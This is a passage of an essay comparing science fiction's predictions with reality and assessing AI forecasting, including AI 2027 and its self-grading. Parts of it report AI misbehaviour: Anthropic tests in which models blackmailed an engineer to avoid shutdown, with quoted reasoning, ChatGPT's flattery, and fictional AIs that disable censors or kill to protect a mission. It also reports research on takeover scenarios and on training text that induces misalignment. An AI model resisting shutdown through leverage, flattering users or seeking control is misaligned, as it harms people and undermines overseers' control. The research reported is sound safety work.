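Some of Clarke's hits depend on generous readings. He imagined small vehicles in which people "can drift slowly and silently" through the sky, and Arb marked this right, although hardly anyone travels that way. Arb also marked right the claim in Clarke's book that the years from 1973 to 1993 produced "no tangible progress in space exploration", even though the two Voyager spacecraft flew past all four giant planets in those years.

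Other scores look harsh. According to the 1986 book, engineers were working on "computers that program computers" and thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb gave this prediction until 2019 to come true and marked it wrong. It looks much better now that software writes a lot of other software, but a hit rate counts a prediction that is a few years early the same as one that never comes true.

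The scorers seldom gave reasons for their ratings. In many rows, their only comment is "trivial ex ante", which they applied to both a correct prediction of faked video and a wrong prediction of male pregnancy. To its credit, Arb published the data and offered readers five dollars for each cell they persuaded it to correct.

How the text is divided into predictions also affects the result. A single paragraph about cars in Clarke's book produced six entries, which are hardly independent tests of his foresight. They include the alcohol detector, automatic collision avoidance and, as a separate item, "electronic safety features". Four count as right and two as near misses.

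Karnofsky says that Arb never used fiction as a source, but Clarke's *July 20, 2019* contains many invented scenes. In one, a married woman places a personal ad for a lover because her husband is six months pregnant. Arb took two predictions from this scene, marking personal ads for casual sex right and male pregnancy wrong. It also treated a baseball team's imaginary line-up as a forecast of surgically improved players. These passages are partly jokes, but they lower Clarke's hit rate when they don't come true.

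### One futurist's scores, from 86% to 7%

Different judges can give the same person very different scores. Admirers credit Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has published predictions since the 1990s, with 127 correct or essentially correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Karnofsky cites two independent projects that scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They found about as many true predictions as false ones for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019. A stricter reviewer who checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions gave him 7%.

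The scores vary partly because the lists of predictions differ and partly because the judges do, so comparing Arb's 44% for Asimov with another assessor's 7% for Kurzweil would be meaningless.

The stricter reviewer wanted to learn from good forecasters. To avoid choosing them in hindsight, the reviewer started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but found nobody on it with a good record. The physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku scored 3% and the British futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly made predictions too vague to score.

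The reviewer blames big ideas applied to subjects the forecaster hardly knew. Kurzweil's big idea is that technological progress keeps accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people can ultimately live. Anyone who had looked at why life expectancy was rising would have expected the rise to slow.

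By contrast, the forecasters the reviewer admired knew one field very well and learned from their mistakes. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50% on his predictions about his own industry. Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft foresaw which technologies would matter, though not when. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

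This explanation is plausible but poorly tested. The reviewer found nobody suitable on the list and so picked the good forecasters from memory, which reintroduces hindsight selection. Clarke's record supports the explanation only in part, since his deep knowledge of rockets helped him predict exhaust speeds but not Moon bases. Heinlein, an engineer who also knew a lot about space travel, had the worst record of the three.

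Professional futurists haven't clearly done better than Asimov and Clarke. A 2002 paper that Karnofsky mentions rated about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a famous book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, as accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener sounded 90% to 95% sure, and so were badly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate fault, and that a forecaster who is right about half the time on interesting questions can be useful as long as listeners don't simply believe him.

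The Big Three gave no probabilities, and Arb didn't try to estimate how sure they were. Nobody scored the predictions of ordinary engineers and journalists from the same years, so the three writers' hit rates have no baseline.

### Handing the scoring to a language model

Arb's work took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for dozens of writers would take a lot of labor. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tried to do part of it with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He gave them an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star* and asked for every technology-related prediction. He then had the predictions scored on Arb's scale of 0 to 2.

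Given the same article and settings, GPT-4o found 6 predictions in one run and 17 in another. The other model, o1, was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17. In a typical run, the automated list included ten of Arb's 14 predictions, and the scores matched for seven of those ten.

Agreement on seven out of ten predictions is promising but weak evidence. Random scores would have matched about a third of the time, and with only ten predictions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer also adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, because the model generally scored more harshly. This makes sense for reproducing Arb's results, but it means that agreement doesn't show that either set of scores is right. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but scoring would still require judgments, such as whether one robot on a dam is enough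 to make a prediction correct.

The four predictions that the model missed were a space station, a return to the Moon "in force", a fall in birth rates towards replacement level, and active government policies against having children. Spicer suspects that the model merged the two about space with similar predictions. He thinks it rejected the two social predictions because it had been told to look for technology and they didn't seem to be about that, though Arb's human readers had kept them.

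With a cheap and reliable scorer, researchers could do what Arb didn't have time for, such as scoring the rest of the three writers' non-fiction, or scoring ordinary engineers of the same period for comparison. They might even be able to score the novels. But Spicer chose an article that states its predictions fairly openly, and one of his main doubts is whether the method would work on texts that only imply them, as most fiction does, including Forster's "The Machine Stops".

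## Artificial intelligence in fiction and as it was built

Science fiction writers imagined thinking machines long before anyone built a computer, but most of their machines were robots. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes artificial workers who eventually kill almost everybody. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls early predictions about computers "ridiculously askew". Writers were so taken with the drama of mechanical men, which hardly anyone outside fiction wanted, that they barely noticed the computer and missed the transistor. They caught up only when computers were becoming common. Harris makes a similar point about personal computers, the web and smartphones.

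A robot is easier to write about than a computer, because it can walk into a room, carry a child or attack someone. The writer can also leave society unchanged, since the robot usually does the job of a servant or a factory hand. Isaac Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie" (1940), is about a robot nursemaid that can play hide-and-seek and snatch a girl out of the path of a tractor but can't speak. The story's talking robot is a huge museum exhibit that can't move and breaks down when the girl asks it an awkward question. Asimov expected agility to come before speech, but engineers achieved speech first. By 2023 a language model could write a passable essay on almost any subject, but nobody sold a robot that a parent could trust to look after a child or even load the dishwasher.

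When writers did turn to computers, they tended to make them bigger. In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), a gigantic computer called Multivac questions a single citizen and works out from his answers how the country would have voted. Asimov was extrapolating from the computers of 1955, which filled rooms and often belonged to governments, but real computers became small and cheap. Vernor Vinge's "The Accomplice" (1967) anticipated computer-animated films but not small, cheap computers. Its characters make a convincing animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*, but somebody has to steal time on a mainframe to do it.

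These examples are mostly well-known stories, so they may not represent the genre. The best check is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a 2019 survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works by the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. They sort the works into four pairs, each a hope and a matching fear. For instance, people hope that machines will free them from work and fear that machines will make them useless. The survey classifies people's feelings about machines rather than how the machines work, so it can't show how many writers put a computer in every home. But a 2018 report for the Royal Society, to which both researchers contributed, found that English-language stories tend to give artificial intelligence a body, usually a human-looking one. The preoccupation with robots therefore seems real.

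### Leinster's logics and Pohl's joymaker

In *A Logic Named Joe*, the American writer Murray Leinster (1946) put a computer in every home. His "logic" looks like a television with keys. It connects to a "tank", a building full of stored facts and recordings, which is linked to others across the country. People use their logics for video calls, weather forecasts, share prices, old programmes and the children's homework. If somebody asks for something dangerous, a censor block rejects the request with a message that public policy forbids it.

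Then a tiny manufacturing fault gives one logic, Joe, a mind of its own. Joe doesn't want to hurt anybody, and the narrator says he only "wants to work right". So Joe switches off the censor blocks and has every logic offer to solve any problem its owner types in.

The logic itself was a moderately hard device to predict. Telephones and television existed, and Vannevar Bush had described his desk of linked documents the year before. Leinster's better guesses are about what people would do with it. A man asks as a joke how to get rid of his wife and receives a method. A fourteen-year-old learns to counterfeit money, and there are 54 more robberies than usual within a day. When the narrator's wife tries to ring the butcher, the screen shows her age, her charge accounts and her husband's wages. She is furious to discover that anyone who types her name can see the same information, and then she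 looks up the neighbours.

The narrator begs a technician to shut the tank down, but he refuses because it does the computing for every business and carries 94% of all broadcasts. He says turning it off would mean going back to a kind of civilisation that people have "forgotten how to run".

Much of this is familiar in 2026. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some users try to get round the refusals. Engineers call a model without such training "helpful-only", a term that fits Joe well. The narrator notices that working out how to poison someone differs "only in degree" from working out a cube root, since both mean answering a question. Leinster saw that a change of degree in what a machine will answer could upset a whole town, much as cheaper cars produced the suburb.

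His logics never make mistakes, though. The narrator finds Joe by asking another logic where he is, and trusts the reply because logics can't lie. Language models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so their users have to decide when to believe them, which nobody in the story has to do. The crisis also ends too easily, when the narrator unplugs Joe and hides him in the cellar. The household is like Russ's suburb again, with a wife at home ordering the meat.

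Leinster's social guesses, like Forster's in "The Machine Stops", follow from a single assumption. Leinster assumed that anyone can ask for anything. Several of his guesses came true together, so they were probably not just luck.

Frederik Pohl's novel *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, serialised from 1965, features the "joymaker", a portable link to a computer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes the novel's briefing for people who have woken up centuries in the future, which lists the joymaker's uses as a telephone, credit card, alarm clock, reference library, secretary and pocket bar. Except for supplying drinks, this is close to a smartphone with an AI assistant, and smartphones became common within about fifty years.

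The briefing calls the joymaker the newcomer's "most valuable single possession", which is a fair guess at how people would feel about their phones. But the largest social change in the novel comes from freezing the dead. Because doctors can revive them, people hunt and kill each other for sport. The Encyclopedia notes that none of the many people now frozen has yet been revived. In this novel, Pohl predicted the device better than the social change.

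### Rules that conflict and orders that conflict

Asimov and Clarke wrote the best-known accounts of how a thinking machine goes wrong, and in both the trouble starts with conflicting instructions rather than malice. Asimov's robots obey three laws. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, it must obey orders unless they would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In "Runaround" (1942), a man on Mercury casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Speedy is expensive, so his makers have strengthened his drive to protect himself. The order pulls him towards the pool and the danger pushes him back, so he runs in circles at the distance where the two balance.

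The makers of HAL, the ship's computer in Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), designed him to give accurate information, but the mission's planners order him to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. He then starts to make mistakes. When the astronauts consider disconnecting him, he kills one of them and the crew members in hibernation.

Asimov's "Liar!" (1941) closely matches a recent AI failure. Its robot, Herbie, can read minds and knows that the truth will sometimes hurt people's feelings. He counts this as harm, so he tells everybody what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

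Herbie and ChatGPT both sacrificed the truth to please the person they were talking to, and both did so because of something their makers had intended to be helpful. But Herbie knows the truth and hides it to obey a law. ChatGPT had no law requiring flattery. It learned to flatter because its training had rewarded answers that people liked.

HAL seems to have an even closer counterpart, though in a test rather than a real incident. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an imaginary engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the reasoning. A model that had the goal of serving American interests wrote that it couldn't do so once decommissioned. It called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and decided to use a man's affair against him.

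Like HAL, the model had a mission, learned that people meant to switch it off, and acted against them. But HAL breaks down because of an order to deceive, and nobody had given the model such an order. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats and so hadn't taught Claude how to behave when working on its own with tools such as email.

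Asimov's picture fits this case badly. Speedy gets stuck because he can't disobey his laws, but Claude had no such laws, only habits learned from examples that didn't cover the situation. When Anthropic trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the figure fell to about 3%. Asimov's laws, which give orders without reasons, resemble the less effective method.

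The likeness to HAL is also weak evidence of Clarke's foresight, because the people who wrote the test grew up with such stories and the models they tested were trained on human writing that includes a great deal about HAL.

### What the stories left out

Hardly any writer expected engineers to make a thinking machine by training it on what people had written. Arthur C. Clarke came close on the method in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where scientists grow HAL's brain through a learning process and nobody can ever know exactly how it works. This describes a modern neural network well, since it is an adjustable web of simple calculations that learns from examples. But Clarke didn't say that the examples would be most of the world's books and websites.

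Lem came closer in a comic story from *The Cyberiad* (1965). An inventor who wants to build a machine poet first reads twelve thousand tons of poetry. He then decides that a poet is the product of a whole civilisation, so he has a computer simulate history from the beginning. Lem saw that the machine would need everything people had produced, but in his story the inventor does the reading instead of the machine.

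Machines in fiction are also usually perfect at facts and baffled by jokes. The first popular chatbots were almost the opposite, writing passable limericks but getting sums wrong. Writers had assumed that a mechanical mind would essentially consist of the skills people learn late and find hard, such as arithmetic and chess. They were right that computers would be good at these things, but wrong to expect the same machine to be worse at conversation.

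Fiction was more accurate about the business of AI. Čapek's and Asimov's robots are mass-produced by manufacturers. But computers that can hold a conversation tend to be almost unique, like HAL or Lem's Golem XIV, and even in Leinster's story, where every family has a logic, only Joe has a mind. In reality, hundreds of millions of people talk to copies of a few models, many for free and others for a monthly subscription. The film *Her* (2013) is an exception among these stories. A lonely man falls in love with the assistant he has bought, then learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time. Apple had released its assistant Siri two years earlier, so Spike Jonze, who wrote the film, had a real assistant to work from.

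The oldest exception, and perhaps the best, is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which the creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a wall and then educates himself from a few books he has found. After reading one of them, Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he decides that his own situation is more like Satan's than Adam's.

### Hostile machines in the training data

Some researchers think something similar happens to language models. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory, due to Marks and colleagues, that a model learns many characters during pretraining and that post-training brings out one of them as the assistant. If most of the AI characters in the text are villains, the assistant may behave like them. Researchers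 call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers intended. It can happen without anyone wanting the prediction to come true, whereas the rocket pioneers read Verne and chose to pursue his goal.

In May 2026 Anthropic blamed the blackmail largely on text that portrays AI "as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) puts this more strongly than the technical post does. Kutasov and colleagues say a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training has gaps, and that it "most likely" got its expectations about AI from science fiction. They found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario wasn't named Claude. This suggests it was falling back on a general idea of how AIs act, but the finding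 doesn't show where that idea came from.

The best experiment so far changed the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), mostly on the same 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For one version, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, using a list of terms that covered HAL. For others, they added millions of artificial documents about AIs behaving badly or resisting the temptation to do so. These documents made up about 1% of the text when they were added throughout training. In another version, the bad examples came only at the end and made up half of the last billion tokens.

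The researchers then asked each version what it would do in thousands of imaginary situations, offering one aligned and one misaligned answer for each. In one situation, adapted from the scenario *AI 2027*, the model had to choose between making its successor loyal to the developers and making it secretly loyal to itself. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
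|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is less alarming than it looks, because both figures are close to the 50% a model would score by guessing. The rise also disappeared on a second set of questions that the added documents didn't cover. After post-training, the version with bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

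The bad examples added late in training are much better evidence that text about AI can do harm. Their effect was well beyond what guessing would produce, carried over to the second set of questions and partly survived post-training. But no ordinary training run ends with text that is half about treacherous machines. The effect of removing AI text is more relevant to ordinary models, and after post-training it was only about four percentage points.

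Good examples had the largest effect, and this effect also carried over to the second set of questions. But the test was simple, since the models only had to pick an answer and never had to carry out a task. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Post-training had concentrated on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than on the deception and power-seeking covered by the questions.

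The experiment also can't show how much of the effect comes from fiction. The removed text included news and research as well as stories, and the added documents imitated research papers, lectures and film plots as well as science fiction. Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately only with stories about good AIs. One set consisted of rewritten old novels, in which Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Both sets of stories worked far less well than the main documents, perhaps because so much of a story is scenery and plot. Nobody in this experiment added only stories about murderous computers to a model's training data, which would directly test whether such stories cause the effect.

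A test on a stronger model found a much smaller effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used some of the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

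The expected differences appeared on the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, though they were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on the good and the bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted on its own, the averages didn't differ significantly. In one test of concern for human welfare, the version trained on the bad examples scored higher than the one trained on the good examples. OpenAI tentatively suggests that either kind of document makes misbehaviour more noticeable as a topic, so the model learns more from its later training.

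AI Futures' *against misalignment as self fulfilling* draws a similar conclusion from earlier work. It accepts that the effect can happen, but argues that it does so only if the text is extremely prominent in training and developers do little to correct the behaviour afterwards. In one experiment it discusses, a model cheated on tests much less after any post-training that dealt with its behaviour. AI Futures has some reason to prefer this conclusion, because it publishes *AI 2027*, a story about a hostile AI. The evidence mostly supports the conclusion, though the late bad examples in the experiment by Tice and colleagues are a partial exception.

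At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its reasons and state of mind. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was aimed at the blackmail test. When the researchers added the stories to other documents about how Claude should behave, blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A large mixture of the two kinds of text cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

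It is not clear why stories helped Anthropic but hardly helped Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories explained the characters' choices. Kutasov and colleagues admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. Their success doesn't prove that stories about bad AIs caused the blackmail, because good examples could fill a gap in the safety training whatever the cause.

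None of this gives novelists much reason to stop writing about murderous computers. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and developers can add examples without anyone's help. That may become harder as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, worries the problem could get far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because their training text about superhuman AI is much darker than their training text about AI in general. Most of the text about superhuman AI is fiction or warnings, so developers will have to write most of the better examples themselves.

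## What this means for forecasting transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. By this definition, a machine that could do every office job would not be transformative if nobody used it. Forecasters can plot test scores and computing power month by month, but they have no comparable chart of how far AI has changed the way people live. A forecast of transformative AI therefore usually starts with a trend in capability and has to infer a change in society from it, which is the step that critics say science fiction writers get wrong.

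### Karnofsky's case for taking the forecasts seriously

Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. People often reply that nobody can foresee such things, and he answered them with Arb's study. Asimov and Clarke got nearly half of their long-range predictions right, though they mostly made them casually, without giving probabilities or weighing objections. People who forecast transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers and written long reports that answer counterarguments, so Karnofsky expects them to do better than the Big Three. Even if they only match Asimov, or do as badly as Heinlein, he thinks their forecasts are good enough for people to take the possibility seriously.

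The argument for taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously only has to meet a low standard, and it does. If a forecast this important has even a one in ten chance of being right, governments have reason to prepare, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

The writers' record gives little idea of how likely a forecast of transformative AI is to be right, because a hit rate is only a good guide to similar predictions. Asimov's successes were things like telephones that display documents. Transformative AI belongs near the top of Arb's difficulty scale, where Arb found very few predictions to score. Forecasts of it are also claims about the economy and culture, where all three writers did worse.

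Predicting when a gadget will arrive also requires much less to go right than predicting a new industrial revolution. Engineers have to make the telephone and some people have to buy it. In a new industrial revolution, firms, schools, courts and families would all have to reorganize. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, yet in 1830 British industry still got about as much power from water as from steam, so someone who had judged the engine perfectly could have predicted a steam-powered economy sixty years too early.

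AI might change society faster than the car did because it could do some of the reorganizing itself. Cars needed people to build and finance roads, but a machine that could do most human work could redesign a firm's procedures, write the software, and train or replace the staff. This is the best reason to think that AI will not repeat the history of the car, but it applies only to machines that are already good at messy, unfamiliar work.

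Some people in the field expect the world to become unrecognisable a few years after AI research is automated, with molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. AI would still have to build these things, and *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) asks them to think harder about what that would take. Clarke's record supports that advice, since he was right about nearly all the computing and wrong about most of what people would build in space.

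### Trends and their causes

Most people who forecast 10 to 50 years ahead have no track record yet, so Luu, the software engineer who scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7% for accuracy, looked at which methods worked for earlier forecasters. He found that extending a curve without understanding what drives it did badly, and he objects to the many long-range forecasts that do this.

Luu's most useful example is the computer chip. Kurzweil saw that chips had improved exponentially and predicted that the improvement would speed up. According to Luu, engineers already knew that the unusually fast progress of those years was temporary, and they expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Universities taught this to undergraduates. Because Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve, he missed what anyone in the industry could have told him. Toffler, by contrast,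 tended to declare that a trend was important and would continue just as it was about to stop.

AI forecasters know some of what causes the trends they project. Companies buy more chips, hire more researchers and find better algorithms. Growth in some of these inputs has to slow down. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing and triples that amount every year would be spending $2.4 trillion a year after five years.

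Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon usually accept this, but think that AI will speed up AI research enough to make up for it. That is uncomfortably close to Kurzweil's argument that better technology helps people improve technology faster, but researchers can now measure whether it is happening. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. The range of uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would matter most to Luu.

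### Why stories mislead forecasters

Telling a story about a machine is one way to predict how it will change society, because the writer has to show people living with it, but it is also an easy way to fool oneself.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people replied more than half the time with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People know these stories are fiction but reason from them as if they were past cases. According to a summary reprinted in *SEQ RERUN The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing*, the events in a story are "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction", so they are not a fair sample of anything. For example, a film about a war with machines needs machines that people can fight, whether or not such a war is likely. Yudkowsky also pointed out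 that a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster would spread probability over many.

Someone who concludes that AI must be safe because *The Terminator* is silly commits the same fallacy as someone who concludes from the film that AI is dangerous, since both treat fiction as evidence.

Detail also makes a story more believable while making it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.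 The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

In the same paper, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been deeply concerned with discrimination. About 85% judged her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Far fewer people make this mistake when asked how many out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, so forecasters can partly protect themselves by thinking in numbers of cases.

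A scenario forecast, which is written as a dated and connected story, combines dozens of such details. Suppose a story makes 30 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. The whole story has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of coming true, but it is still very well informed, because on average 27 of the 30 claims will be right.

Vernor Vinge, who wrote "The Accomplice", thought stories would fail for a deeper reason, which is that a writer can't set out the plans of a character far more intelligent than himself. In a 1993 essay he predicted that people would soon create minds more intelligent than their own, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He said science fiction writers had noticed the problem early, because those who tried hardest to work out what technology would do had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Campbell had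 once rejected Vinge's idea for a story about a superhuman mind, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge avoided the problem by confining such minds to the outer parts of the galaxy, leaving ordinary people free to have adventures elsewhere.

Some things about a future with superhuman machines may still be predictable. A beginner who plays the world chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. He can do this only because he knows the champion is trying to win, but people disagree about what a superhuman machine would try to do. Even a forecaster who is right about the general outcome has little chance of predicting the events that lead to it.

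### "What 2026 Looks Like" and *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to use stories as forecasts began in August 2021, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026.

*Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, whereas Kokotajlo had predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, whereas he had predicted 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected never came. He foresaw the first two events but expected them too late. He was wrong about the propaganda because he misjudged what people would do with the technology.

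Alexander is a sympathetic judge, since he later wrote a scenario with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's piece also raises a selection problem of the kind Cowen warned about. He wrote it for a workshop where other people wrote futures too, and it became famous because its predictions did well. A fair test needs a story that readers picked out before they knew how accurate it would be.

*AI 2027* is such a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published it in April 2025, and it immediately attracted enormous attention. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI agents to speed up its own research. In 2027 the agents take over the programming and then the research, and by the end of the year they are far more intelligent than any person. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing and the machines kill nearly everyone, while in the other, the Americans slow down and keep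 control. Kokotajlo and Lifland presented the story as highly uncertain and hoped it would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare".

Writing out the months in order is useful because the authors have to decide what happens when two developments meet, such as what a government does when it learns that a company's new model is good at hacking. Writers who sent explorers to the Moon without a television audience never had to decide how two developments would interact. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks specific ones are still worth making because they give people definite hypotheses to examine, even unlikely ones.

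Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. That describes its form accurately but doesn't show that its predicted dates are wrong.

The authors did not all think the dates equally likely. Lifland says in the interview that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, so Kokotajlo then thought that faster and slower outcomes were about equally likely. In a comment under a sceptic's post called *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the authors puts the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, which means he gave about an 80% chance that AI would develop more slowly. Slower development would therefore be consistent with his forecast, even though the story would be wrong.

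### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first year with what actually happened. For each number in the story, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the forecast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the forecast pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
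| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. They grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated a simple average. That choice is sensible, but others might reasonably have used a different method.

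One grade also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The length of coding task that AI could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph they originally showed readers. They explain that the graph contained an error.

They graded the rest of the story passage by passage, with comments instead of scores, and concluded that most of it was on pace. They had written that computer-using AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find many users, which seems right. They had also imagined coding agents taking instructions through Slack or Teams, two office chat programs. They didn't find especially heavy use of either, but counted the "spirit of the prediction" as correct, much as the commentator at Black Gate accepted voicemail as a match for Heinlein's house telephone.

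Elsewhere they judged themselves strictly. They called their description of how companies train models an easy prediction, because it was already true when they published it. They also admitted that they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the lead was two months at most.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the grading in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at 70% to 90% of the forecast, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The pace may have risen partly because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include the SWE-bench miss. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, listed no newer grading among its posts.

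The worst misses in August were social and political. The story's largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI, which hadn't increased in the survey used to measure it. The authors think they may have picked a poor survey, since AI seems to them a much bigger topic than it was a year earlier. The story also had the Chinese government recognize AI's importance in mid-2026, merge the country's projects and try hard to acquire computing power, which apparently hasn't happened. The authors did better at predicting what customers would pay. Revenue, which also depends on what people do with a technology, had run slightly ahead of the story by the end of 2025.

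Kokotajlo uses the grade to stretch the story's dates. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and at 65% of the pace, 21 months become about 32. The takeoff to superhuman machines would then begin in late 2027 instead of January, and end in mid-2029. This method assumes that everything slows down by the same factor. If machines improve at 90% of the forecast pace and governments react at 30%, events happen in a different order from the story's, and governments may react only after the machines have taken over the research.

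A good grade for 2025 is also weak evidence about 2027. Suppose that when the story was published, a reader gave it a 20% chance of being right, and thought unreliable but impressive agents were 80% likely in 2025 if it was right and 60% likely if AI progress was going to be slower. Seeing those agents should raise the reader's 20% only to 25%. The early chapters mostly describe things that both camps expected, and they disagree about what comes after.

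The newer forecasts by Kokotajlo and his coauthors are conditional and describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The condition makes sense because the forecasts also serve as warnings. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and a successful warning should prevent the outcome it describes. But the condition also means that nobody can count the forecasts as wrong if governments slow AI down.

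### Forecasts that depend on one number

Critics have gone after the calculations behind the dates as well. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, criticised the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. In one version, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, that one and all the later ones together take

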